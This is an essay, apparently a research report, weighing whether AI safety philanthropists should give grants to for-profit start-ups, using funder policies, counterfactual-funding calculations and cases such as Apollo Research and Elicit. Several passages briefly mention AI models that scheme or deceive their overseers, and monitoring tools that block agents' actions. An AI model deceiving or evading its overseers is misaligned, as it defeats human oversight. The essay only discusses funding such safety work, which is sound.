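# Should AI safety grantmakers fund for-profit companies?

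## How AI safety funders treat companies today

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either because someone misuses them or because people lose control of them. Much of it depends on philanthropy, which usually funds nonprofits, university laboratories and individual researchers. But some of the work is done by start-ups, which sell interpretability tools (software for studying what happens inside an AI model), run evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves), or sell software for monitoring AI systems in use. These companies can also raise money from investors, so philanthropic funders have had to decide whether to support them, and on what terms.

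A start-up with an interpretability tool and a handful of customers might apply for $200,000 from a fund whose donors want to reduce risks from AI. The money might get a useful tool adopted a year earlier. It might also raise the value of the founders' shares, or pay for something an investor would have paid for anyway. The fund could decline, give the money outright, restrict it to one project, or ask for shares in return.

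A for-profit, or company, has owners who may receive its profits or sell their shares. A nonprofit may earn revenue, but it has no owners and may not pay out profits or sell shares. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public benefit named in its charter. A grant is money given for a stated purpose, with no ownership in return and normally no repayment. Funders call a grant to a company "non-dilutive" because it leaves the existing owners' shares unchanged. An equity investment buys a share of the company or a right to shares later.

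Most of the published rules discussed here come from three organisations, none of which has a general ban on funding companies. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and other large donors on which grants to make. EA Funds pools donations of all sizes and belongs to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises rounds of grant recommendations, chiefly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

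### Coefficient Giving's calls for proposals

Coefficient Giving's rule for companies varies from one call for proposals to the next. Open Philanthropy's 2024 *Request for proposals* on AI governance invited applications from people in industry, as well as from academics, nonprofits and independent researchers. Its subject areas included two that companies work on, model evaluations and the security of model weights. In a footnote, Open Philanthropy said it was open to restricted grants for projects inside for-profit companies, but expected these to be "somewhat rare, for logistical reasons".

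A restricted grant pays only for a named project. General support, which an organisation may spend as it likes, was available only to US charities with 501(c)(3) status, their foreign equivalents, and 501(c)(4)s, which are US nonprofits with more freedom to lobby. The interpretability start-up could therefore have asked for money to build a public tool or run a study, but not to run the business. The grants could still be large for a young company, since Open Philanthropy typically began with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Open Philanthropy could also pass an application to more than 20 other philanthropists, whose limits on funding companies might differ from its own.

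The stated reason for the rarity is administrative, and does not imply that companies do worse work or need the money less. Coefficient Giving came closer to such a judgement in a later call, its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. It accepted for-profits but preferred nonprofits, and warned that a company's project would "have to clear a higher bar". Individuals faced the same higher bar, which suggests that the preference was not only about profit. The call gave no reason for the preference and did not specify how much higher the bar was. Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8–10 million on the call, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million, and counted experience of building or marketing a widely used product in an applicant's favour. It stopped taking applications in February 2026 and later that month announced that it was winding down its Forecasting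 Fund, so the higher bar no longer applies to any open programme.

The largest of these calls has no published rule on companies. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on technical AI safety research offered roughly $40 million over five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million, across 21 research areas. Several of these areas, such as monitoring a model's internal activity, are close to what interpretability start-ups sell. But the grants for whole organisations were for research institutes, nonprofits and focused research organisations (which set out to solve one technical problem over a fixed period). A company would have had to apply for a discrete-project grant, which covered salaries and expenses for a single piece of work lasting six months to two years. Money also went to companies as suppliers rather than grantees, because researchers could spend their grants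 on access to commercial AI models, cloud computing and data from specialist firms.

Deena Mousa, a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, listed for-profit entities "where structured appropriately" among the eligible applicants for a call that took applications until August 2026. The evidence is too thin to show a trend from treating companies as rare exceptions to welcoming them conditionally. Different teams ran the calls, on different subjects, so it seems safer to conclude that Coefficient Giving has no single public policy on companies. The calls also cover only part of its giving. Coefficient Giving explains on its *Apply for Funding* page that it finds most opportunities through its own research, and it has at times invested in companies as well as making grants.

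### The Long-Term Future Fund and its successor

EA Funds was long the more natural place for a small start-up to apply. Its Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 on average. The fund covered the long-term future in general, though in its last years it dealt mostly with risks from AI.

*EA Funds is more flexible than you might think*, a post from early 2021, told prospective applicants that EA Funds had few constraints apart from some legal ones, and that anyone in doubt should assume it could fund them. But the post mentioned companies only once, using a for-profit start-up as an example of an applicant for which EA Funds might not be the right funder, and which it might refer to Open Philanthropy or to investors sympathetic to effective altruism.

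The fund still paid for work at a start-up that spring. EA Funds' *May 2021* payout report records a grant of $37,500 to Sam Chorlton, whose company BugSeq analysed genetic sequencing data online. The money was to hire a bioinformatician to work on metagenomic sequencing, which reads genetic material from environmental samples and could help detect new pathogens early. The grant was for biosecurity rather than AI, but it shows how the fund reasoned about a company.

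Daniel Eth, a guest manager who wrote up the decision, first asked whether the technology was worth advancing. He judged that it favoured defence over attack, and he liked BugSeq's work on detecting mutations in viruses, which might reveal genetic engineering. He then looked at the company. Chorlton had supplied confidential details of the organisations BugSeq worked for, and a Canadian government programme had offered $37,500 if BugSeq found matching funds, which might effectively double the grant. Eth remained unsure how much good BugSeq would do, but thought the grant was worth funding.

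The write-up treats customers and outside money as signs of competence. It does not discuss whether investors would have paid for the new employee or who would gain if BugSeq became valuable. It also mentions no shares or repayment. Those omissions may reflect the size of the grant more than a considered view, since the fund was able to make more elaborate arrangements. The same EA Funds report describes $100,000 for NOVID, a pandemic-warning app. Ozzie Gooen, another guest manager, assessed NOVID much as he would a technology start-up. The fund structured the money as an advance. If SFF later decided to give NOVID more than $100,000, the next $100,000 would go back to the Long-Term Future Fund. Any repayment would come from another philanthropic source, and the fund would have no claim on the app's earnings.

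Four years later, in August 2025, EA Funds announced on its page *We fund outstanding projects focused on social impact* that the Long-Term Future Fund was prioritizing US and UK charities, for operational reasons after a pause in grantmaking. Other applicants, including companies, could still apply but had to expect a longer wait.

The fund closed in 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, written by one of the outgoing managers, explains why. Other grantmakers had entered the field, the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and there was friction with CEA over unusual grants. Only the friction involved companies. Grants to for-profits, like those to individuals and those close to policy advocacy, were legally complex and took a disproportionate amount of time. The manager admits to gradually adjusting which grants to consider to suit CEA's operations.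 This is one person's account, and it does not separate the problems with companies from those with individuals or advocacy. Still, it suggests that a fund can end up avoiding companies even without a rule against them.

EA Funds replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time team. The *Transformative AI Fund* page describes early-stage grants for individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with new projects, typically between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely above $300,000. The page neither lists companies as eligible applicants nor rules them out. The clearest statement is in a footnote to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, which says that grants to for-profits remain within the new fund's scope and that EA Funds and CEA are working on smoother procedures for them. The interpretability start-up can therefore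 apply, but it has little information about how the new team will judge a company.

The old fund's remaining money went two ways. About $0.9 million was to seed the new fund, and the outgoing managers kept control of about $2.8 million, most of it to be spent through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Oliver Habryka, one of their number, launched in 2026. There the position of companies is explicit. According to *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, any nonprofit, for-profit or individual may apply, and the launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, promises donors that the platform will handle the legal checks for all three. The first round was to distribute about $20 million. (Manifund, another philanthropic platform, has gone further and co-founded an incubator for software start-ups, Surplus, which *Find funding fast* describes.)

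### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's separate route for companies

Lightcone Commons allocates money using the S-Process, a method it took from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Evaluators rank the applications, and funders choose how much weight to give each evaluator. SFF publishes the resulting recommendations but doesn't pay out any money. Companies get their money from Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), a public benefit corporation whose main client is Tallinn. According to SFF's March 2026 rules, SFC passes the money on to companies as non-dilutive grants.

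The route is open to companies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Companies elsewhere may have to accept stricter conditions, such as firmer commitments to open-source development, so that the spending satisfies US charity law and norms. Nonprofits can apply from most countries. Companies also wait one to three months for background checks. Charities typically receive their money within about 20 business days, but checks by the intermediary that holds the donation can add one to three months, so companies don't always wait longer. SFF cannot recommend money to individual researchers unless an established organisation sponsors them.

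The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to distribute $20–40 million in total in its 2026 round. It required companies to be incorporated already and to have a company bank account. SFF would decide case by case whether to give a company a grant or invest in it. Applicants could see the standard letter for companies that receive a grant.

That short letter, *Grant Funding Award*, describes the money as "non-dilutive (i.e., non-investment) funding" and names Tallinn as its source. The company may spend the money only on the purpose stated in the letter, unless SFC agrees otherwise in writing. It must produce any reports SFC specifies and protect Tallinn and SFC against legal claims that arise from its business. It may not transfer its rights under the grant. The terms also bind the company's successors.

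SFC asks for no shares and no repayment, even if the company is later sold for a large sum, and the letter sets no limit on profits. The letter also has no clause for recovering misspent money, although SFC could presumably sue for breach of the terms. On paper, this is about as close as a company can get to being treated like a charity.

A requirement to release work as open source may burden a company more than any other grant condition. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* states that recipients must, by default, release all intellectual property as open source, with exceptions where publication would make the work less effective, as with the design of components that reveal tampering. Competitors and safety researchers could then use whatever the grant paid for. The standard letter has no such clause, so SFC would have to write the duty into the stated purpose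 or add a term. For the interpretability start-up, whose software may be the main thing an investor would pay for, this duty could matter far more than the absence of a claim on its shares.

The same start-up would thus meet quite different terms depending on where it applied.

| Funder and programme | Are companies eligible? | What a company can receive | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, AI governance call | Yes, but rarely | Grant for one project | No general support |
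| Open Philanthropy, technical safety call (2025) | No stated rule | Possibly a project grant | Legal checks, as for all applicants |
| Coefficient Giving, forecasting and reasoning call (closed February 2026) | Yes | Grant, typically $100,000 to $1 million | Higher bar than for nonprofits |
| Long-Term Future Fund (closed 2026) | Yes, in practice | Grant, such as BugSeq's $37,500 | Lower priority than charities from 2025 |
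| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | Not named; in scope according to the outgoing managers | Grant, typically $10,000 to $150,000 | None stated for companies |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, through SFC | Yes, normally in four countries | Non-dilutive grant or investment | Background checks; open-source release by default |

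## The case for funding companies

Most of the published case for AI safety companies is advice to founders. In *Don't default to nonprofit*, Carol N and Austin Chen (2026) advise people who want to help AI go well and have to choose a legal form. They see a company as another way to do good, one that can earn money only from benefits it can withhold from people who don't pay. They argue that organisations tend to drift towards whatever their structure rewards, so founders should ask which source of money best tracks the value their project is meant to create. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, published a similar essay, *AI safety needs startups*, by Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes. They concede that markets are "terrible at pricing safety", but think the alternatives lack the resources, feedback and distribution to make AI safer at scale.

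The advocates have a stake in the question. Chen, co-founder and chief executive of Manifund, was raising money at the time for Surplus, its start-up incubator. Mawby is building an AI safety company, and Landes helped to start BlueDot's incubator programme. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published his argument when Apollo converted into a company. Geoff Ralston's Safe AI Fund invests in safety start-ups, including Apollo. The advocates have first-hand knowledge of the business but offer little data, so most of the case has to be judged on its reasoning.

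Carol N and Chen's most persistent critic is Ben Stewart, who investigates AI grants for Longview, an organisation that advises donors and directs grants. He was previously a research fellow at Open Philanthropy. Commenting under the essay in a personal capacity, Stewart agreed that founders should consider companies but thought Carol N and Chen had understated the drawbacks.

### Capital and growth

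A company can sell shares to investors, use the money to build a product and put the revenue into further growth. Mawby and Landes estimate that venture capital in AI was about $190 billion in 2025. One start-up, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, a sum they compare to a year's spending by some of the largest AI safety grantmakers.

Those figures describe investment in AI generally, but investors will evidently also put large sums into at least one kind of safety work. Alice, a company that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses and whose clients include Anthropic and Google, raised $140 million in August 2026, as Dina reported in *Schwartz* (2026). That is more than three times what Open Philanthropy offered in its 2025 call for technical safety research.

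Research may also need money on that scale. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn (2026) expects AI systems to do more of the work of designing evaluations and attacking models. He thinks an organisation might usefully spend $10–100 million on computing for such work in 2026 or 2027. Philanthropists could pay for this, and he thinks they should fund more of it, but he guesses that investors move faster on average.

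Carol N and Chen argue that a company's potential for growth outweighs a nonprofit's main financial advantage, tax-deductible donations. A donor who pays tax at 37% can give a charity $100 of pre-tax income or give a company the $63 left after tax, so the charity gets 59% more (1/0.63 − 1). They think an extra 10-percentage-point chance of growing tenfold is worth far more than this. If the company otherwise ends up the same size as the nonprofit, that chance raises its expected size to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times the nonprofit's, a gain of 90%.

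So the company comes out ahead, but only by about a fifth (1.9/1.59). The two options break even when the extra chance of tenfold growth is about 6.5 percentage points, and Carol N and Chen give no evidence that the real figure is higher. The calculation also assumes that an organisation ten times as large does ten times as much good. If impact instead rises with the square root of size, tenfold growth only roughly triples it. The chance of growth then adds about 22% to expected impact, while the larger donation adds about 26%, so the nonprofit comes out ahead. However, the nonprofit's tax advantage shrinks to 32% for a donor taxed at 24%, and it doesn't matter to a company that can run on investors' money.

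Stewart doubts that size and impact go together. A few companies earn most of the profits, and impact is probably concentrated too, though less so. To get near the top on either measure, founders usually have to obsess over it, and they can't obsess over both. Stewart has no interest in companies that are good at profits but mediocre at impact, and those that are good at impact but mediocre at profits might have achieved as much if they had been nonprofits. This argument rests on a general impression of how founders succeed, and Stewart allows for exceptions. But it weakens the calculation for the companies that matter most to it, because those that grow tenfold are likely to be the ones that put profit first. Chen accepted part of the point, saying he would not direct more philanthropic money to NVIDIA or SpaceX.

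### Feedback from customers

Nonprofits typically go back to their donors every 3 to 12 months, and grantmakers often have to reason about what people they will never meet would want. Customers decide, sometimes within seconds, whether a product is worth paying for. Mawby and Landes add that a research programme can survive for years by persuading grantmakers and other researchers, even if it is never useful to anyone who would apply it. A company with a useless product runs out of money, and its failure is visible to everyone.

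Sales, though, only show what customers want to buy. A bank might buy monitoring software because it stops an AI agent from leaking passwords. That sale is weak evidence that the software would catch a far more capable model that was trying to deceive its overseers, and most of the people such a model might harm are not part of the bank or its shareholders. Carol N and Chen themselves reject the idea that profit proves benefit, because companies can make money while harming third parties. Ralston, an investor, goes further in *How profits can drive AI safety*. He thinks purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to work for some of the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems.

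Hobbhahn is the most precise about when sales would be a good guide. The AI systems that eventually pose extreme risks must resemble present ones closely enough for today's tools to carry over, and the problems customers pay to solve must overlap with the extreme ones. He sees such an overlap in access controls, for example, which protect a company against malicious insiders now and might restrain a misaligned model later. A good interpretability method would also help with both ordinary and dangerous faults. He admits that the whole case depends on these conditions and should not convince anyone who thinks safety requires theoretical progress first. Safety monitoring is his most promising example, but he wrote in January 2026 that it had yet to be confirmed in practice.

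An organisation can also learn from paying users without having shareholders. Manifund is a nonprofit that mostly supports itself with a 5% fee on donations made through its platform, and its staff like the fee because donors will leave if they find the platform useless. This feedback is a good reason for safety organisations to charge where they can, whatever their legal form.

### The shortage of grantmakers

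AI safety has relied on a small number of trusted grantmakers. Carol N and Chen expect funding to grow a hundredfold, largely from people made rich by companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and doubt that the number of grantmakers can keep up. Companies can grow without waiting for grantmakers. Chen also complains of "funder chicken", in which each funder asks why another isn't paying. He says it has held up his fundraising for weeks to months, whereas investors compete to invest in promising companies.

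Stewart draws the opposite conclusion from the same expected funding. With plenty to give away, grantmakers could decide faster, pay for more ambitious growth and worry less about who else might pay, so the next few years might be the easiest time in history to found an ambitious nonprofit. Carol N replied that grantmakers may be slow because they fear funding harmful or poor projects, in which case a larger budget won't speed them up. Stewart thought the worry was reasonable but remained optimistic, without giving details.

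Stewart also tried to measure whether investors are more efficient than grantmakers. Venture capital firms move roughly $4–8 million per employee per year. Coefficient Giving, at about $1 billion a year and 170 employees, moves about $5.9 million, and mainstream philanthropic organisations move $1–5 million. These figures are rough (an AI model supplied those for venture capital) and don't measure the quality or speed of decisions. They suggest that investors handle more money mainly because there are many more of them, in which case philanthropy could catch up by hiring. Longview's *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, a job notice from 2026, sought one to three people for an organisation that was "rapidly scaling" its grantmaking. Three new grantmakers would be far short of a hundredfold increase, and the outcome of the dispute will probably depend on how many more are hired.

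A start-up without revenue also depends on other people's judgement. Carol N and Chen acknowledge that it needs the trust of venture capitalists instead of grantmakers. Mawby and Landes still see an advantage, because there are many more investors than grantmakers to try if one loses interest.

### Shares, pay and credit

Companies can offer early employees equity and pay market salaries with less scrutiny than nonprofits face. According to both essays, this should attract better technical staff. That is plausible, especially when the competing employer is a leading AI company, but neither essay compares hiring at similar safety nonprofits and companies.

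Chen's more ambitious claim is that shares record who deserves credit. Jensen Huang and Elon Musk are far richer than the median employee of NVIDIA or SpaceX, and he thinks this allocates credit much better than nonprofits do. The founder of a successful charity has to hope that grantmakers notice. Chen wants people who have done good work to gain more power over what happens next, as successful technology founders do when they sell their companies and invest in new ones.

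Stewart answered that high pay is a poor sign of who created the value. Chief executives may be paid so much because they influence their own boards, or because much of their pay is in shares, and many senior engineers probably contribute more than executives who earn far more. A company's board also judges performance mainly by profit, so Chen's scheme would replace a grantmaker's judgment of impact with that of people who hardly consider it. This seems the better argument, because shares divide up what buyers will pay for, which for safety work may be quite different from how much it reduces risk.

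Stewart accepted part of Chen's point, agreeing that companies reward extreme success much better than nonprofits do and that nonprofit funding should change to correct this. Charity salaries can also rise higher than many founders assume. Stewart's example was the Gates Foundation's chief executive, who earns $1.7 million a year. The remaining gap in rewards is the fortunes people can make from company shares. Carol N and Chen value these because they can fund the next generation of safety work, as Dustin Moskovitz's has. Stewart replied that one more private fortune adds little if philanthropic money is about to become abundant.

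### Safety work inside products

Mawby and Landes compare a request to an AI application with a card payment, which passes through a shop's terminal, a payment processor and a card network before it reaches the bank, and can be checked for fraud at any of those points. The AI request passes through filters, routing software and monitoring systems as well as the model. A company that supplies one of these layers can add a safety check for all its customers at once. It also learns how people misuse AI in practice. Once a safeguard is on sale, governments can require businesses to buy it.

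The mechanism is sound, but the precedents make the case for start-ups look stronger than it is. Mawby and Landes cite WhatsApp's message encryption, Apple's protection of fingerprint data and Volvo's three-point seatbelt. All three came from companies that already had a large market, and none had been founded to sell safety. The seatbelt spread partly because Volvo gave the patent away, and a young company might find it hard to give away its only valuable asset. Products sold to businesses also come late, after an AI developer has trained and released a model. Hobbhahn still thinks the biggest opportunity to improve safety lies within the leading developers, with outside products as additional layers of defence.

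### Apollo Research and Elicit

Apollo Research is one of two organisations that have tested these arguments by moving from nonprofit to company. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It said that demand for evaluations was growing fast, that it thought it would struggle to meet this demand as a nonprofit, and that safety research needed to be much larger. Investors offered more than it wanted to raise in its first round. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation, and reserved board seats for directors who are allowed to put the mission first. Philanthropic funders were to keep paying for part of its governance work and some of its research.

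By May, according to *Apollo Update May 2026*, Apollo had a San Francisco office and a product, Watcher, which monitors AI coding agents and blocks their actions. Its researchers had made evaluations their second priority, behind more basic work on whether future models will scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate, which was not an obviously commercial choice. In November Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months and could publicly explain the limits placed on them. Ten months is a short time, and although Apollo has shown that it can raise money and widen its work, it has not shown that Watcher's sales make advanced AI safer.

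Apollo's conflict of interest comes from having AI developers as customers, and being a nonprofit had not removed it. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), published two months before the conversion, Apollo Research already asked the organisations it worked for to pay market rates, though it refused fees that depended on the result and any separate grants or investments from them. This complicates one of the exceptions that Carol N and Chen allow, for watchdogs over AI developers, which they think probably shouldn't take the developers' money.

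Elicit, an AI tool for finding and summarising research papers, has a longer record. It began inside Ought, a nonprofit that wanted machine learning to help people reason about hard questions. In 2023 Ought's independent board sold the intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation and kept a stake in it. Ought (2023) said the change would let Elicit raise funding and scale up, and that the stake made the deal prudent for the nonprofit. Most of the staff moved to the new company, and Ought expected to do little for the next few years, though it might resume its activities if Elicit returned profits.

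Elicit is good evidence that a company can reach many users, but much weaker evidence that one can reduce AI risk. It had $9 million in seed funding and over 200,000 monthly users when it became independent, and by October 2026 it said that more than 5 million researchers trusted it. These two figures count different things, so they don't give a growth rate. Elicit's product now serves scientific research in general, including reviews of clinical trials. That fits Ought's mission of better reasoning, but any reduction in AI risk is indirect and hard to measure.

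Some organisations may also convert to for-profits because funders require it. Luthien, a smaller organisation that became a public benefit corporation in 2026, said that grant cycles were too slow for its market and that its start-up accelerator accepted only for-profits.

### From founders to funders

Carol N and Chen advise founders to ask who benefits from their work and whether any of those people can pay, and to rely on donations only if nobody can. This advice does not give philanthropists a reason to fund companies. If anything, it is a reason to fund other work, because the projects best suited to being companies have customers and investors to support them. Carol N and Chen would leave basic research and public advocacy mostly to nonprofits, and Hobbhahn adds theoretical work and most AI governance. Those fields have few sources of money besides philanthropy. A fund that agreed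 with both essays might advise the interpretability start-up to incorporate and give the $200,000 to a theorist instead.

Grants to companies don't relieve the shortage of grantmakers either. Someone still has to assess each application, and the Long-Term Future Fund found that companies took up a disproportionate amount of its time. Chen himself wants large philanthropic funders to pay mainly for results and leave the early funding of companies to investors, some of them charities.

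The case for a grant therefore also has to show that the money would make useful safety work happen sooner or better than it otherwise would. Hobbhahn offers partial support for this. He thinks a market for advanced safety products can be created now but would take years to appear by itself. He suggests that funders pay for six months of exploration, after which the money would become either a donation or a stake in a company. Mawby and Landes argue that even a six-month head start could matter if powerful AI is close. How much time a philanthropist's money would save depends on what investors would have done without it.

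## The case for holding companies to a higher bar

If an investor would have given the interpretability start-up its $200,000 anyway, a grant from the fund changes very little. A funder can still fund companies but expect their projects to beat the best nonprofit alternative by some margin. The size of that margin depends largely on counterfactual funding, which is the money a project would have received from others if this funder had declined.

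### How much better a company's project must be

Suppose a company and a nonprofit each ask for the same sum to carry out one project. There is an 80% chance that investors would fund the company's project anyway, so a grant to the company adds 0.2 of a project on average. There is a 10% chance that other donors would fund the nonprofit's project, so a grant there adds 0.9. The company's work must then be 4.5 times as valuable per dollar (0.9/0.2) to be an equally good use of the money. This multiple depends heavily on the estimate for investors. It falls to 1.8 if the chance that they would fund the project is 50%, and rises to 18 if the chance is 95%.

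This calculation leaves out the value of funding a project sooner. Suppose newer AI systems would make a monitoring tool obsolete in three years, and investors would take six months longer than the fund to pay for it. A grant then gains a sixth of the tool's value even if investors would have paid eventually, so it buys about 0.33 of a project (0.2 + 0.8/6). If the same delay applies to the nonprofit, a grant there buys about 0.92, and the required margin falls from 4.5 to 2.75.

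Mawby and Landes think such delays are common, because markets leave profitable gaps open for years. Their example in *AI safety needs startups* is Stripe. People had been paying online since the 1990s, but no one gave software developers a really convenient way to accept payments until 2010. Such a gap is a good reason to start a company but a weaker reason to give one a grant, because Mawby and Landes say the market lacked determined founders and don't suggest that it lacked money.

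Investors might also want the start-up to keep its tool private or drop research that doesn't sell. If the investor-funded version had half the public value of the grant-funded one, a grant would buy 0.6 of a project (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), and the company's work would need to be only 1.5 times as valuable as the nonprofit's. The funder gets this benefit only if the company uses its freedom from investors' demands, which is one argument for a condition such as open-source release.

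The effect of a grant also depends on where investors put the money it displaces. Ralston's Safe AI Fund would presumably put it into another safety start-up, so the grant would indirectly help that company too. A general venture capital firm might put it into almost anything, including a company that only makes AI more capable.

### What investors have already funded

Several safety companies have had little trouble raising money. The closest match to the interpretability start-up is Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models and sells tools based on that research. Less than a year after its founding, Goodfire raised $50 million in a 2025 round led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic taking part (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150 million from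 a group led by B Capital, at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

Firms that test the security of AI models have also attracted investors. Irregular raised $80 million, led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, when it already had millions of dollars in annual revenue (Irregular, 2025). The money came in two rounds only weeks apart, according to Calcalist. In May 2026, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) announced $40 million for Gray Swan, led by Wing Venture Capital and Madrona. The same month, White Circle, a young Paris company that monitors businesses' AI systems, reported raising $11 million from backers who included senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic (Fortune, *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue*, 2026).

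Goodfire, Irregular and Gray Swan raised a combined $320 million in these rounds. A funder considering a similar company would be right to assume that investors might fund it.

However, these are the companies that succeeded. To estimate an average safety start-up's chance of investment, a funder would also need to know how many had looked for investors and failed. A company that applies to a charitable fund may also be unusual. Investors may have already turned it down, which would make the grant more likely to matter but might also be a bad sign about the company. The 80% in the example seems reasonable for a firm with a security product and paying customers, but it could be much too high for a firm with only a research idea.

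Apollo Research's history suggests that the bar should rise as a company matures. Its first investment round, led by the venture firm 50Y, was oversubscribed, so by January 2026 a grant for its product would probably have replaced investors' money. But Apollo began as a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant from that earlier period. That grant may have made a large difference even though investors were later keen, so a funder should not treat a successful later round as proof that the first grant was unnecessary.

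All these rounds came before the sharp fall in AI shares in autumn 2026, so they are a less reliable guide to what investors would do now. If investors have become more cautious, companies should face a lower bar. If the chance of investment fell from 80% to 60%, for example, the required margin would fall from 4.5 to 2.25.

### Work that customers will not buy

Investors fund products they expect customers to buy. Gray Swan sells software that blocks dangerous behaviour in deployed AI systems, and an automated attacker that looks for weaknesses before release. It trains both on data from a public competition in which more than 15,000 people try to break AI models. Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* attributes its investment in Gray Swan to the size of the demand, arguing that businesses will limit AI agents to small projects until they can secure them. A philanthropist who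 funded a similar product would be competing with Madrona.

Mawby and Landes accept that AI safety also needs much work that businesses won't currently pay for. Companies do some of this work themselves. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* featured a study of why some traits of AI models become more common during training, alongside its commercial monitoring tool, Watcher. The study might help developers avoid training models that deceive them, but it is hard to see which customer would pay for it. Goodfire's new funding was also meant for both research and products, according to one of its investors in Work-Bench's *Goodfire raises $150M Series B to advance the frontier of AI interpretability*.

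It therefore makes more sense to apply the counterfactual test to the project than to the company. A grant restricted to research that nobody would buy could pass even at a firm with plenty of investors. But money is interchangeable, so if Goodfire had already planned to spend $1 million of its own on a study, a $1 million grant for that study would free the same amount for its sales team. The funder needs some evidence that, without the grant, the company would drop the work, do it later, or do it without sharing it.

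The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on emerging technologies, offered grants of $10,000 to over $300,000 in its 2025 call. For-profits could apply but had to justify their need for a grant, according to a summary, *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant*. This requirement is more useful to applicants than Coefficient Giving's unexplained "higher bar" because they know what they have to prove.

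Funders' choices also affect which companies investors will back. Eric Ho, who later co-founded Goodfire, pointed out in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* (2023) that a company selling evaluations would have to compete with nonprofits that offered them for free. If philanthropists pay for free evaluations, fewer investors will back a company that charges for them, and the nonprofits will then look more dependent on philanthropy than they might have otherwise.

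### Mission drift

A company might also take the grant and gradually stop doing the work that justified it. This is an example of mission drift, in which an organisation moves from its stated purpose towards whatever its sources of money reward. Hobbhahn gave one of the most detailed warnings about it in a comment under Ho's list, while Apollo was still a nonprofit.

Hobbhahn described two ways a safety company could drift from its mission. It might start selling a product only to pay for its safety research, then find that it had to move its best people to the product to survive. Or it might set out to evaluate the most advanced AI models, then notice that only a few organisations build them, while many businesses with weaker models would pay for tests of their own applications. He feared that "it's very easy to rationalize all of these decisions in the moment", since growth and revenue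 can help a safety organisation. By the time the founders have doubts, some investors and employees will care only about the product. He concluded that profitable safety work was possible but hard, and that founders should take money only from people who shared their mission.

Another commenter replied that all these points amount to saying that people could do better work if they didn't have to worry about profit. That is true, but only people with another source of money can stop worrying about profit, and in 2023 many didn't have one. The reply will be weaker if philanthropic funding grows as much as Carol N and Chen expect.

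Apollo is now a test of Hobbhahn's own warning. It plans to sell its monitoring tools first to companies at the forefront of AI agents and then to a broader market, which is close to the second path he described. It has put product work in a separate team, and the first of its reserved board seats went to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is independent of the company and its funders. These are sensible precautions, but the other two members of the three-person board can outvote him unless the company's rules give his seat extra powers.

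The evidence on how often safety companies drift from their mission comes mostly from two developers of AI models. *Why AI safety should be for profit* favours companies but lists OpenAI among the counter-arguments. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and by 2024 had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. About half of its safety researchers left that year, complaining that safety had become a lower priority.

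Anthropic is the more disputed case. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021 to put safety first, and its leaders said early on that it should work on models close to the state of the art without racing ahead. It now competes to build the most capable models. A commenter on *AI safety needs startups* thought that safety companies "almost inevitably devolve into making things worse", and would hold any new one to a very high bar. One of the essay's authors replied, agreeing that Anthropic was now speeding up AI development but pointing out that it had also used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The author did not know of enough other cases to call this a pattern, and thought research and advocacy organisations had distorting incentives too.

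Two cases don't establish how often companies drift from their original aims. They are also poor comparisons for a small software firm, because training the most advanced models takes enormous sums and building a monitoring tool doesn't. And OpenAI's nonprofit origins did not prevent its change of direction. But a funder doesn't need to know how often companies drift. It can ask whether the company it is considering would earn more by doing something less useful, and Hobbhahn's examples show what to look for.

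The risk also depends on the grant. If the interpretability start-up receives money for six months' work on a public tool, it has little time to drift, and the tool remains available even if it does. A grant towards general costs, made in the hope that later sales will improve safety, is much riskier.

### Evaluators paid by the developers they test

An evaluator has a particular reason to drift from its mission, because its customers may be the developers whose models it judges. A developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) warns that auditors who compete for such contracts may start "rubber stamping", which it says happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. The bias need not be conscious. The paper's many co-authors include staff from Apollo and METR, which have dealt with the problem in opposite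 ways.

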